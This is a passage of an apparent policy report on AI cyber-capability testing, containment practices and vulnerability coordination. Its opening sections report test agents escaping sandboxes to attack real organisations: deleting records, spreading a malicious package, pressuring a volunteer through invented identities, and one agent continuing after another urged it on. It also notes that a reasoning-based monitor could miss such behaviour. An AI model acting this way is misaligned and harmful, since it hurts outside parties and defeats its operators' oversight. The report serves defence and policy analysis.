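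Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, copying user data in bulk and deleting records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model then entered that company's database. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

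Anthropic halted its hacking tests on 23 July, the day the review began, and had found all three incidents by the next day. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress called it troubling that the earliest incident, from April, had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic initially reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

In August, while collecting records for an independent review by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records from many kinds of testing and training and found nothing else as serious. The September total was four incidents in seven runs.

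By September Anthropic had also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reasoned as if the real internet were part of the simulation. Its researchers then reran parts of the records with altered evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says the models were reckless and favoured evidence that justified continuing. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

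Newer models take severely harmful actions less often, but still often enough to need containment. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took such an action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for its successors, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

### Why the rate per run is a poor forecast

Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006 is a rate of 0.0043%. Five days after Anthropic published its figures, AISI reported a rate about 1,900 times higher. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. In ten runs (8.2%), agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, a rate of 21% for that model.

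In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into an open-source project. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI then cut off all access to the tested models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, as Pinsent Masons reported.

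The two rates differ so much mainly because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, while most of Anthropic's runs were probably sealed. The chance of an incident depends on how often a test leaves a way out and how often an agent uses it, and Anthropic's figure combines the two. If only 100 of its 141,006 runs had an open connection and a task that pushed the agent towards using it, the rate among those runs would be 6%, not far from AISI's.

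Four of Anthropic's six runs were repeats of the same test, so the six were not independent evidence. If the company had repeated that test a thousand times, it might have found hundreds of break-ins without any change in the models. The break-in rate can also change with a new model or a new test network.

A tester who needs 299 runs to rule out a 1% success rate would have about a 1.3% chance of an incident at Anthropic's incident rate. At AISI's rate, about 25 of those runs would go wrong. These figures also don't measure how much harm each run does. A single Mythos 5 run put malicious code on 15 systems, and OpenAI's agents shared what they found, so one agent's success helped the others.

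### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The practices build on NIST's existing guidance for cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is ordinarily the target. They need a new definition of an incident because here the AI system is the source.

The agencies call such an event an "SI control incident", using the administration's term "super intelligence". According to the National Law Review, it occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The measures must define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. The policies can be implicit, so Anthropic's cases appear to qualify even though its instructions set no limits on where the models could look for the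 flag.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an agent follows instructions that an outsider hid in a web page, the result is not a control incident. OpenAI's case is harder to classify. One of its agents hesitated to attack a real company, then went ahead after another agent wrote "GO". This is probably a control incident, because the operator had not directed the action and the other agent was not obviously an adversary.

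A near-miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. Irregular's open connection would have been a near-miss if Irregular had discovered it before any agent used it.

The table sets each practice against the July cases.

| Stage | Practice | Likely effect on the July cases |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Limit agents' access, use machines once where possible, and allow only approved connections through a monitored gateway | Would have stopped Anthropic's incidents; OpenAI's agents broke through an approved service |
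| Prepare | 2. Rehearse responses, assess risks, and start or resume only when senior leaders accept the risk | Could have delayed OpenAI's restart, if its leaders had known about May |
| Detect | 3. Monitor the model, scaffold, machines and network | Would probably have shortened both companies' incidents |
| Detect | 4. Keep agents away from the monitors, and attack the monitors to find weaknesses | Relevant to Mythos 5, whose reasoning could mislead a monitor |
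| Respond | 5. Preserve weights, logs and test environments | Could have saved the messages that OpenAI's rebuild erased |
| Respond | 6. Shut down affected agents, pause similar ones and revoke credentials | Could have ended OpenAI's incident before the break-in |
| Recover | 7. Check that containment works before restarting | Might have found the new route that OpenAI's agents used on 8 July |
| Report | 8. Tell affected parties | Could only limit damage after detection |
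| Report | 9. Tell the government | Could have warned other testers about May |
| Report | 10. Tell the public, where appropriate | Prompted Anthropic's review once OpenAI did it |

For Anthropic, the first practice matters most. A blocked connection would have prevented the break-ins regardless of what the models concluded about their surroundings. But both companies thought the environment was already sealed, so someone would have had to test the connection before the first run.

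OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents still got out by combining several unknown flaws. Under the guidance, operators should expect this, which makes the later stages more important. One check suggested under practice 7 is to replay the earlier escape, but that might have missed the route the agents found in July. Human testers or a second model would have needed to look for new routes.

The fourth practice addresses a problem that Anthropic found when it tested its monitors on the old records. A monitor that read the model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught such behaviour. Monitoring network traffic has the further advantage of not relying on the model's explanation, and a network alert exposed the AISI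 incident.

Participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It eventually wants serious problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown.

The reporting practices separate legal duties from voluntary steps. An operator should share timelines and records with the organisations its agents harmed, including those the agents used only to reach the final target. It must meet any legal duty to report a cybersecurity incident to CISA or the police. The practices also encourage it to send details of control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, and to tell the public as early as feasible. The Vanguard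 USA noted that a Senate bill would go further by requiring large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

Victims may need that sort of deadline. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga counted about 30 disclosures of unauthorised actions by agents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm one at three companies. Many organisations keep their logs for 90 days, so a victim that hears late may be unable to find out what the agent did.

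OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July did not prevent every later incident. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, but AISI's agents began acting on the open internet on 25 July.

### How much realism a test needs

AISI allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it. An agent that cannot download a missing tool or read about a newly published flaw may fail at an attack it could carry out in real life, so testers would underestimate how dangerous the model is. AISI accepts that it did not reconsider this choice quickly enough as models improved. It already used finer network controls in its other tests, and staff must now justify internet access each time.

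Testers can supply much of what an agent needs by copying common tools and public documentation to a local server inside the range. They could measure how much realism this loses by giving a weaker, better-understood model the same tasks twice, once with the local copies and once with a closely supervised internet connection. If the scores barely differed, there would be little reason to connect the stronger model.

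Realistic detail, which testers add to ranges partly because models can recognise tests, also makes it harder for a model to detect when it should stop. Anthropic's research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real, and at first concluded it was a complete replica. Clear instructions about which systems are in scope would help, but AISI's experience shows their limits. Its instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, according to OpenAI (2026), but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

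During a test, testers have to remove the refusals that stop a model from hacking, but they can leave on the controls that keep an agent on its assigned task. OpenAI found that the instructions and scaffold used in ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. Testers would need to check that these did not also lower the models' scores.

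Safety is hardest to reconcile with statistical reliability, because ruling out an ability takes many failed runs with large budgets. OpenAI's incident happened mainly because agents went to extreme lengths on tasks that no model had solved. The runs that would strengthen a finding that a model lacks an ability are therefore also among the most dangerous. AISI is adding checks that each task can be solved inside the range, because faulty instructions had led some of its agents to infer that this was impossible.

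Agents also need a way to abandon a task. In Anthropic's January incident, the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Letting a model stop early can lower its score, but testers can record that it stopped and decide whether to try again. For most runs, the reduction in risk justifies a slightly less realistic network. Testers could reserve open connections for a few runs that staff watch live and can cut off at once.

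### What a classified facility adds and puts at risk

David Sacks wrote in a post quoted by Federal News Network that the June order's framework is meant for models that represent "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". The government would therefore be testing the models whose behaviour is hardest to predict.

A classified facility's networks are separate from the public internet, so a mistake like the one at Irregular would be less likely, and an agent that left its sandbox could not easily reach a company like Hugging Face. It might instead reach other classified systems, and Mythos found vulnerabilities in some of those within hours. The test range also has to be separate from the facility's other networks.

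Secret testing also excludes some of the people who limited the damage in July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, and a volunteer rejected the malicious code from AISI's test. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had published an account of the incident. If an agent escaped during a test at an NSA facility, other testers might never hear about it. The NSA could reduce this problem by giving CAISSI an unclassified account of each failure to share with them, with the targets and secret tasks removed.

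To keep its tasks secret from the developer, the facility may also have to hold a copy of the model's weights, which would give thieves a second place to steal them from. After the July incident OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its research model, but no developer could do that to a stolen copy. In April SiliconANGLE (2026) reported claims that outsiders had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. Such access is a much smaller loss than stolen weights, because a company can close a misused account.

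The agent under test could steal its own weights. The October practices single out copying weights and running a model where nobody monitors it as channels for operators to restrict. The simplest protection is to keep the weights on separate machines from the ones that run the agent's commands. Even an agent that took over the whole range would then have to break into another system to copy itself.

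NIST's draft security guidance for AI data centres, Special Publication 800-239, divides responsibility among the operator, the tenants and the model's owner, with more emphasis on the operator, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. In a government facility, the operator would usually be the government or its contractor. A developer could not sue under the June order alone if its weights leaked. The developer could ask the agency to delete its copy of the weights after the review, but they would then have to be transferred again for each retest.

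## Whether coordinated scanning gets flaws repaired

When a model finds a flaw in real software, the danger lasts until somebody writes a fix and the people who run the software install it. Section 2(d) of the June order created a clearinghouse to speed this up. In July the White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, was already receiving and ranking reports. Officials have explained the early steps better than the later ones, and they have not published how many reports Gold Eagle has received or how many flaws it has helped to fix.

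### One flaw, from report to patch

Suppose a bank's security team uses an AI model to examine an open-source library that unpacks compressed files. The model finds that an attacker could use a specially made file to take over any computer that opens it. Two volunteers maintain the library, and hundreds of companies have built it into their own products.

The bank can write to the volunteers directly or send a report to Gold Eagle. CISA wants people to use Gold Eagle for flaws found with AI and to keep using an older system, VINCE, for "traditional vulnerability disclosure", according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, is a website where a flaw's finder, the software's makers and a coordinator can work on a case privately. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon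 University's Software Engineering Institute launched it in 2020 and ran it with CISA's sponsorship. On 17 September 2026 CISA replaced it with VINCE-NT, which CISA hosts and manages itself, according to SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026).

Gold Eagle filters reports before they reach VINCE. CISA's fact sheet of 14 August, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, describes software for the "ingestion, validation, and deduplication of AI-enabled vulnerability reporting". Validation means checking that the flaw is real, but CISA has not explained whether the software reruns the bank's demonstration or a model just reads the report. A working demonstration probably helps. Jay Gazlay, CISA's acting head of vulnerability management, told a conference on 28 October that he needs "to see proof" before telling anybody to act, according to MeriTalk's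 *CISA Official*.

*Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026) describes how analysts at Idaho National Laboratory, which supports CISA's disclosure work, check for duplicates by searching old cases and Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each flaw a number. The catalogue won't include a flaw that another bank reported last week if it is still secret. Only a coordinator that has received both reports can match them, which is one of the better arguments for a central clearinghouse.

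The government has not published Gold Eagle's rules for ranking flaws. The law firm K&L Gates notes in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) that CERT/CC and CISA already share a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. Analysts using it answer questions such as whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they could automate an attack, and how much harm it would do. The answers lead to a decision, such as "track" or "act", instead of a numerical score.

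If the report meets CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure, the agency opens a case in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). An analyst then puts the bank in touch with the volunteers. According to CERT/CC's *For Reporters*, a finder who reports anonymously, without an account, cannot join the case, so the volunteers could not ask that person questions there. Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, an older page, the agency may publish the flaw 45 days after first trying to reach the volunteers if they never reply, even without a patch. The same page exempts these reports from the process in which agencies decide whether to keep a flaw secret for their own use.

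It is less clear who writes the patch. At the launch, a senior White House official said "a team of industry and government engineers" was working to rank and fix flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The administration has not said how many engineers are involved or who employs them. The volunteers still decide what goes into their library, so they would have to review a patch even if someone else wrote it.

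Once a patch is ready, the coordinator can publish the flaw. CERT/CC's *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026), a note from 16 November, is an example of a finished case, although it may not have involved Gold Eagle. Apple's file system can treat "ß" and "ss" as the same letters in a file name, but several archive tools compare names byte by byte. An attacker can use the other spelling to get past a tool's list of protected files and overwrite one of them. Several companies had the same flaw, so if one had published its fix early, attackers could have tried the same attack on the others.

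Each company that uses the library must then install the patch. The bank might do this in an afternoon, but a water company might not know that its billing software contains the library. Gold Eagle cannot order companies to install the patch. At launch, SC Media described the programme as mainly a coordination mechanism and noted that the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day.

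### How duplicates create a backlog

Suppose Gold Eagle receives *n* reports a week, a share *d* of them are duplicates, and its analysts can review *c* reports a week. If the analysts read everything, the backlog grows by *n* − *c* a week. If software removes the duplicates first, it grows by *n*(1 − *d*) − *c*. With 1,000 reports, 40% duplicates and capacity for 500, the backlog grows by 500 a week without the software and by 100 with it. After a year, a new report would wait about 52 weeks without the software and about ten with it.

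The real numbers may be larger. Gazlay said Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, though MeriTalk gives no time period for that figure. If there were 200,000 reports a year and 40% were duplicates, analysts would have to review about 2,300 unique reports a week to keep up.

The CVE catalogue gives a rough lower limit on how many flaws people are finding. It gained more than 67,000 entries from January to 18 September 2026, about 1,800 a week, and one forecast put the year's total at about 96,000, according to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026). The September count had already passed the 66,000 that FIRST, an international association of security teams, predicted in mid-2026 for the whole year.

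The increase is sharper for individual projects. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026) reports that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now receives about 70. A team able to handle 20 a month would fall behind by 50 each month. Removing duplicates would let it keep up only if they made up more than 70% of the total, which may be the case for some projects. In May, Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the project's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

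Software that removes duplicates can merge reports of two different flaws in the same function because they look alike, and the maintainers may then fix one flaw and never hear about the other. Reports sent straight to maintainers also bypass Gold Eagle's filter.

Even a perfect filter would not increase the number of people writing patches. If analysts confirm 500 flaws a week and maintainers can repair 200, the backlog of unrepaired flaws grows by 300 a week. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs made this objection in July, saying that Gold Eagle "risks optimizing the wrong bottleneck" (Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*). He argued that security teams already had more repairs than they could finish before AI models began finding more flaws.

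Ranking flaws by seriousness is the best answer to Krell. Gazlay thinks most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored", for example because they affect systems that outsiders cannot reach. If a third of the 500 confirmed flaws were serious, maintainers who could repair 200 a week would have time to repair all the serious ones.

But AI also makes flaws harder to rank. Gazlay's team used a leading model to turn a relatively minor flaw, which could only stop a program from working, into one that let an attacker run code remotely. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, has warned that models can chain low- and medium-severity flaws into a serious attack. Analysts may therefore need to re-rank flaws they had safely ignored when a better model comes out.

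### What the government can add

The White House expects Gold Eagle to reduce duplicate scanning. Suppose two banks each plan to spend $20,000 scanning the same encryption library. If the clearinghouse persuades one of them to scan a different program, the same money covers two programs instead of one. Some repetition is still useful, because a second scan with another model may find flaws the first missed. Officials have not explained how they would decide when a program has been scanned enough.

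They also have no control over most of the people who scan. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security told Cybersecurity Dive that coordination "only works on the people inside the tent", and that researchers outside it would keep scanning whatever they liked. She thought coordination could more realistically stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans. Lorenc doubted that anyone would think to report a flaw to Gold Eagle first, but thought it could be useful when a flaw needed national coordination.

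The government's knowledge of attackers could be more valuable. If intelligence agencies learn that a foreign group is targeting water companies, the clearinghouse can prioritize flaws in the software those companies use without revealing why. It can also tell operators what to do when no patch exists, such as disconnecting an old pump controller from the internet. Lorenc called this kind of advice "a really important role for the government".

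Small organisations would probably benefit most, since a town's water department cannot hire people to track thousands of new flaws a month. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, made this point in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

Volunteer maintainers could also benefit. Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, called them "important partners" at the launch, and Cybersecurity Dive expected Gold Eagle to focus on open-source software. A volunteer would much rather receive one confirmed report with a proposed patch than 30 unconfirmed reports of the same flaw. The clearinghouse could also publicise patches that users have written for versions the maintainers no longer support.

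Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security company Corridor, sees no need to create something new. He thinks private companies already coordinate well, and that Congress gave the public role to CISA. He would rehire the agency's staff and rebuild its relationships with industry. Stamos and Lorenc both have a stake in the question, since Chainguard runs a private clearinghouse called Athena that Corridor helped create. Their doubts about Gold Eagle's reach are still plausible, and Moussouris shares many of them.

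Moussouris is particularly critical of the Treasury's leading role. She argued that researchers and software makers have trusted CERT/CC for decades and have working relationships with CISA, while the Treasury has neither that trust nor those relationships. Supporters can answer that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, and the Treasury knows the banks. That is a better reason for the Treasury to be involved than for it to lead work on hospitals and power stations.

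She also warned that CERT/CC had too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait weeks or months. CISA has since taken over the VINCE platform, but it is also short of staff. VINCE-NT saves some time by automating part of the work of publishing advisories, but an analyst may still spend days messaging a sceptical company to persuade it that its product has a flaw.

A central store of unpatched flaws is also an obvious target for spies and criminals. An attacker who stole the list from one government system could use it to break into many companies without having to search for flaws. VINCE has held details of unpatched flaws since 2020, but Gold Eagle could greatly increase the number. The worry became more concrete in November, when intruders got into some systems at the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, according to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*, though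 nobody has reported a connection to Gold Eagle.

The government could reduce the damage from a theft by leaving the most sensitive material with the maintainers. Gold Eagle needs enough detail, such as the affected file and function, to recognise a duplicate, but it does not have to keep a working exploit once an analyst has confirmed the flaw. The administration has not said what Gold Eagle keeps or for how long.

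### The private clearinghouses

At least five private coalitions to secure open-source software appeared within about two months of one another in 2026. The table compares Gold Eagle with the three most similar to it.

| Clearinghouse | Who runs it | What happens to a reported flaw | Who receives the fix first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon | Software checks the report and removes duplicates; qualifying reports become VINCE cases | Undisclosed |
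| Lightwell (premier service) | IBM and Red Hat | Red Hat writes a patch for the exact version the customer uses | The customer |
| Athena | Chainguard | Chainguard patches the flaw privately and rebuilds the software | Members, before the flaw becomes public |
| Akrites | The Linux Foundation | A shared response team helps to fix it | Not stated |

Lightwell and Athena provide patches, which addresses the shortage Krell described. IBM and Red Hat have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to Lightwell, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A customer with access to a model such as Mythos reports a flaw. Red Hat then judges how serious it is, writes a patch, agrees it with the original project's maintainers and delivers a digitally signed program that the customer only has to install. Large companies often need this because they run old versions of a library for years, and the maintainers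 may have fixed only the newest version.

Athena began after two banks, BNY and JPMorganChase, told Chainguard that they were finding more flaws in open-source software than they could fix. Members pool the flaws they find, and Chainguard gives them a repaired version of the software before anyone announces the flaw. Members that run networks or security products can also block attacks that exploit the flaw in the meantime.

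This arrangement protects members while everyone else still has the flaw. It may even increase the danger to outsiders, because someone who obtains the repaired version can compare it with the original and work out what was wrong. The government's best reason to run its own clearinghouse may be that a rural hospital will never join Athena. For that reason to hold, officials would have to publish who receives a fix from Gold Eagle and when.

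With so many clearinghouses, duplicate reports could multiply again. BNY and JPMorganChase are also early customers of Lightwell, so either bank could send the same flaw to Red Hat, Chainguard and the government, and three teams might check it. The Linux Foundation intends Akrites to be a common hub that collects findings from the other projects and passes them to maintainers. Anthropic and OpenAI have joined Akrites. Anthropic has also promised to take part in Gold Eagle, but the administration has not named the participating companies. Lorenc expects finders to eventually follow a flowchart showing whom to tell and in what order.

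### How long repairs take

Most of the available figures are counts of flaws found. Anthropic, for example, reported thousands of zero-days when it launched Project Glasswing. By early July Athena had "processed" more than 40,000 vulnerabilities, some of which its members had found through Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme called Daybreak. Chainguard rated 42% of them critical or high in severity. Neither count measures how many of the flaws have a public patch, let alone how many users have installed one.

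The evidence on flaws that attackers use is more worrying. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, said in March that patches lagged behind exploits by seven days on average. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that companies took a median of 43 days to fully patch a known exploited flaw, up from 32, according to GitLab's *What CISA’s new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* (2026). Only 26% of such flaws were fully fixed.

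Gold Eagle could shorten the wait for a patch by helping defenders find and fix a flaw before attackers know about it. It has less influence over how long companies take to install the patch. If a patch came out ten days sooner but companies still took 43 days to install it, attackers would have the same six weeks to study the patch and exploit the flaw.

The federal government has more power over its own civilian agencies. CISA keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and sets a deadline for agencies to deal with each one. After the June order, it revised its rules to give more weight to the actual risk of an attack, and agencies now have three days to deal with the most dangerous flaws.

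CISA applied the new approach to Ivanti Connect Secure, a device that lets employees reach their office network from home. Attackers had broken into organisations through it by combining three flaws. On Friday 30 October CISA added two of them to its catalogue and gave agencies until Monday to fix one and until 13 November to fix the other, according to Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026). It also told agencies to look for signs of a break-in. A patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside, and these attackers could evade Ivanti's tool for detecting tampering.

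Even compulsory deadlines do not guarantee repairs. The catalogue had more than 1,600 entries by July, and Krell said agencies were missing their deadlines. CISA's orders generally do not bind private companies, which run most of the country's banks, hospitals and power stations.

To tell whether Gold Eagle shortens any of these delays, officials would need figures from before it began. Moussouris urged them in August to establish a baseline, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". Officials could publish the number of distinct flaws received each month, the median number of days to a patch, and the share of federal systems that had installed the patch 30 days after its release. None of these figures would help an attacker find an unpatched flaw.

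### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, attackers learned of two serious flaws in the programming language PHP before a patch was ready. Up to 70% of the world's websites use PHP. Security researchers had discovered both flaws, which let an attacker run code on a web server without a password.

The PHP Foundation warned on 20 October that a patch was coming and released it the next day, but word had already leaked. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the hours before the announcement. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the number reached tens of thousands within 45 minutes of the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and later millions, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* (2026).

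Prince counted attempts, and one attacker with an automated tool can make a great many, so his figures do not measure how many websites attackers got into. Fast patching and traffic filters may have stopped many of the attempts.

CISA added the flaws to its catalogue on 26 October, five days after the patch, and gave agencies until 29 October to fix them. An agency that waited for the deadline would have been exposed for eight days while attackers were already trying to exploit the flaws. Some organisations could not patch because they used PHP 8.1 or earlier, which no longer receives updates. CISA told them to take those systems offline until they could upgrade.

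It is unclear whether the flaws went through Gold Eagle, but the case illustrates a choice the clearinghouse will face. Telling more organisations about a flaw in advance helps them prepare but makes a leak more likely. If each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking it, and the chances are independent, telling ten of them gives about a 10% chance of a leak. Telling 100 raises it to 63%. For a flaw in software as widespread as PHP, it may be safer to tell only the few companies, such as Cloudflare, that can filter attacks for everybody else.

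### Legal protection for those who report

A company that reports a flaw may create evidence against itself. Suppose the bank tells Gold Eagle about a weakness in its own payment system, and thieves exploit it a month later, before the bank has finished the repair. Customers could sue and cite the report as proof that the bank knew. A lawyer gave banks a similar warning in July, according to *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026).

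The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the main protection against this. If a company meets the act's conditions, the act limits the company's liability for sharing information about cyber threats, which can include software vulnerabilities. It also exempts the shared information from public records requests and protects companies that work together on security from antitrust claims. In July a senior administration official told reporters that without the act Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged".

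Congress originally gave the act ten years. It lapsed during the government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 and again briefly in early 2026, before Congress extended it to 30 September. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported that a temporary funding law passed in September kept the act from lapsing a third time. That extension runs out on 11 December 2026.

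A longer renewal has wide support but is stuck in the Senate. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that it include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The House has put an extension to 2035 into its annual defence bill, and 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep it there (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 2026). But in July the Senate failed to open debate on its own version of the defence bill.

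In early December, some lawmakers feared that the defence bill would fail for the first time in decades, mainly because of disagreements over the war with Iran and the size of the budget. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that negotiators were considering attaching it to the next temporary funding bill. When Republicans lose control of the Senate in January, Paul will lose the chairmanship that has helped him block a long renewal.

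Even while the act is in force, a report to Gold Eagle may not qualify for its protection. K&L Gates asked in July whether reporting through a university's platform counted as sharing with the federal government, and whether reports had to go through the government's designated channel. CISA's move to its own servers eases the first doubt. It also removes one advantage of the old system, since a company may be more willing to confide in an independent research centre than in a government agency. Critical infrastructure companies can apply for separate protection under a programme that keeps their information from the public and regulators.

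Individual researchers have weaker protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people who look for flaws in good faith. A future administration could withdraw that policy, and it does not stop a company from suing a researcher or a state from prosecuting one.

If the act lapses on 11 December, its terms will still protect information that companies shared under it beforehand, but reports sent afterwards would not have that protection until Congress acted. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies may be especially reluctant to report a flaw that has no fix yet. Early reports to a clearinghouse would also do the most good for those flaws.

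## Joining tests, early access and repair in one sequence

The June order covers the benchmark, early access and the clearinghouse in separate clauses, but they could work as one process. A high benchmark score would lead the NSA director to designate a model. The developer would give the government access, then let trusted partners use the model to scan important software. Gold Eagle would pass the flaws these partners found to people who could fix them, and the developer would release the model to everyone once the worst flaws had patches.

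### Which links exist

The order creates the early links in this sequence but not the later ones.

| Link | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark result to designation | In the order | Section 3(a) |
| Designation to government access | In the order, but optional | Section 3(b); developers already gave CAISI unreleased models |
| Government access to partner access | In the order, but optional | Section 3(b) |
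| Partner access to scanning | Reported practice | Project Glasswing worked this way before the order |
| Scanning to the clearinghouse | Possible | Anthropic has promised to take part in Gold Eagle, but the order does not require partners to report there |
| Repair to public release | Possible | No clause makes a release wait for patches |

Section 2(c) of the White House order brings the two halves closer together. It told CISA to help public agencies and operators of critical infrastructure get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". It gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. But CISA's deadline was 2 July, a month before the benchmark was due, so CISA may have had no covered models to offer.

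It is also unclear how often anyone has used the early links. In late August the NSA's deputy director did not say whether the voluntary arrangement was fully running, according to the ExecutiveGov article *Tim Kosiba*. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, for Axios, that by 6 December the agency was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowing their release. He also wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but he did not name the models or his sources. If he is right, officials can delay a release when they want to, but nobody has reported that they did so to give software makers time to write patches.

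### A worked example

Suppose a developer finishes a model called Heron early in 2027. The NSA director designates it on 26 February, and the government's access begins on 1 March. The developer allows the full 30 days, so 40 trusted partners receive Heron on 31 March. They scan for ten days and report the serious flaws on 10 April. The developer releases Heron to the public on 12 May, six weeks after the partners received it.

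This schedule is fairly generous. GPT-5.6's partners had the model for only 13 days before its general release. If Heron's partners also had 13 days, its general release would come three days after they sent their reports.

Software makers' time to write patches in private depends on who found the flaw. Many finders set a deadline and publish the details when it passes, even if there is no patch. This puts pressure on slow makers and lets users protect themselves without a patch, such as by switching off the affected feature. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets the deadline at 45 days after the first report, with exceptions for flaws that attackers are already using or that require changes to a technical standard. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* describes 45 to 90 days as the normal range and advises both sides to treat a deadline as a starting point for negotiation.

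CISA negotiates a date with the maker and takes into account how long customers will need to obtain, test and install the patch.

Google's security research team, Project Zero, used to give makers 90 days to write a patch and users another 30 to install it. It dropped the extra 30 days on 13 November 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explained that attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so keeping the details private after the patch is released gives users "a false sense of secrecy". The 90-day patch deadline will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

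Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the disclosure deadline for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027. The deadline drops from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Anthropic will allow longer for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update.

| Policy | Time from report to publication | Date for a flaw reported on 10 April 2027 |
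|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, serious flaws | 30 days | 10 May |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | 25 May |
| CISA | Negotiated; 45 days or more if the maker does not cooperate | 25 May at the earliest |
| Project Zero | 60 days | 9 June |

Only Anthropic's deadline falls before Heron's release. A maker could meet either of the other fixed deadlines and still have no patch when the public gets the model.

Shorter deadlines would help only if software makers could meet them. Software companies told Project Zero that a sudden change might lead them to fix its reports ahead of more dangerous ones, or to give up on the deadline. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, expects that volunteer maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Anthropic has already missed some of its own deadlines. In November it had still not published some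 serious flaws that it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

### What is still open at release

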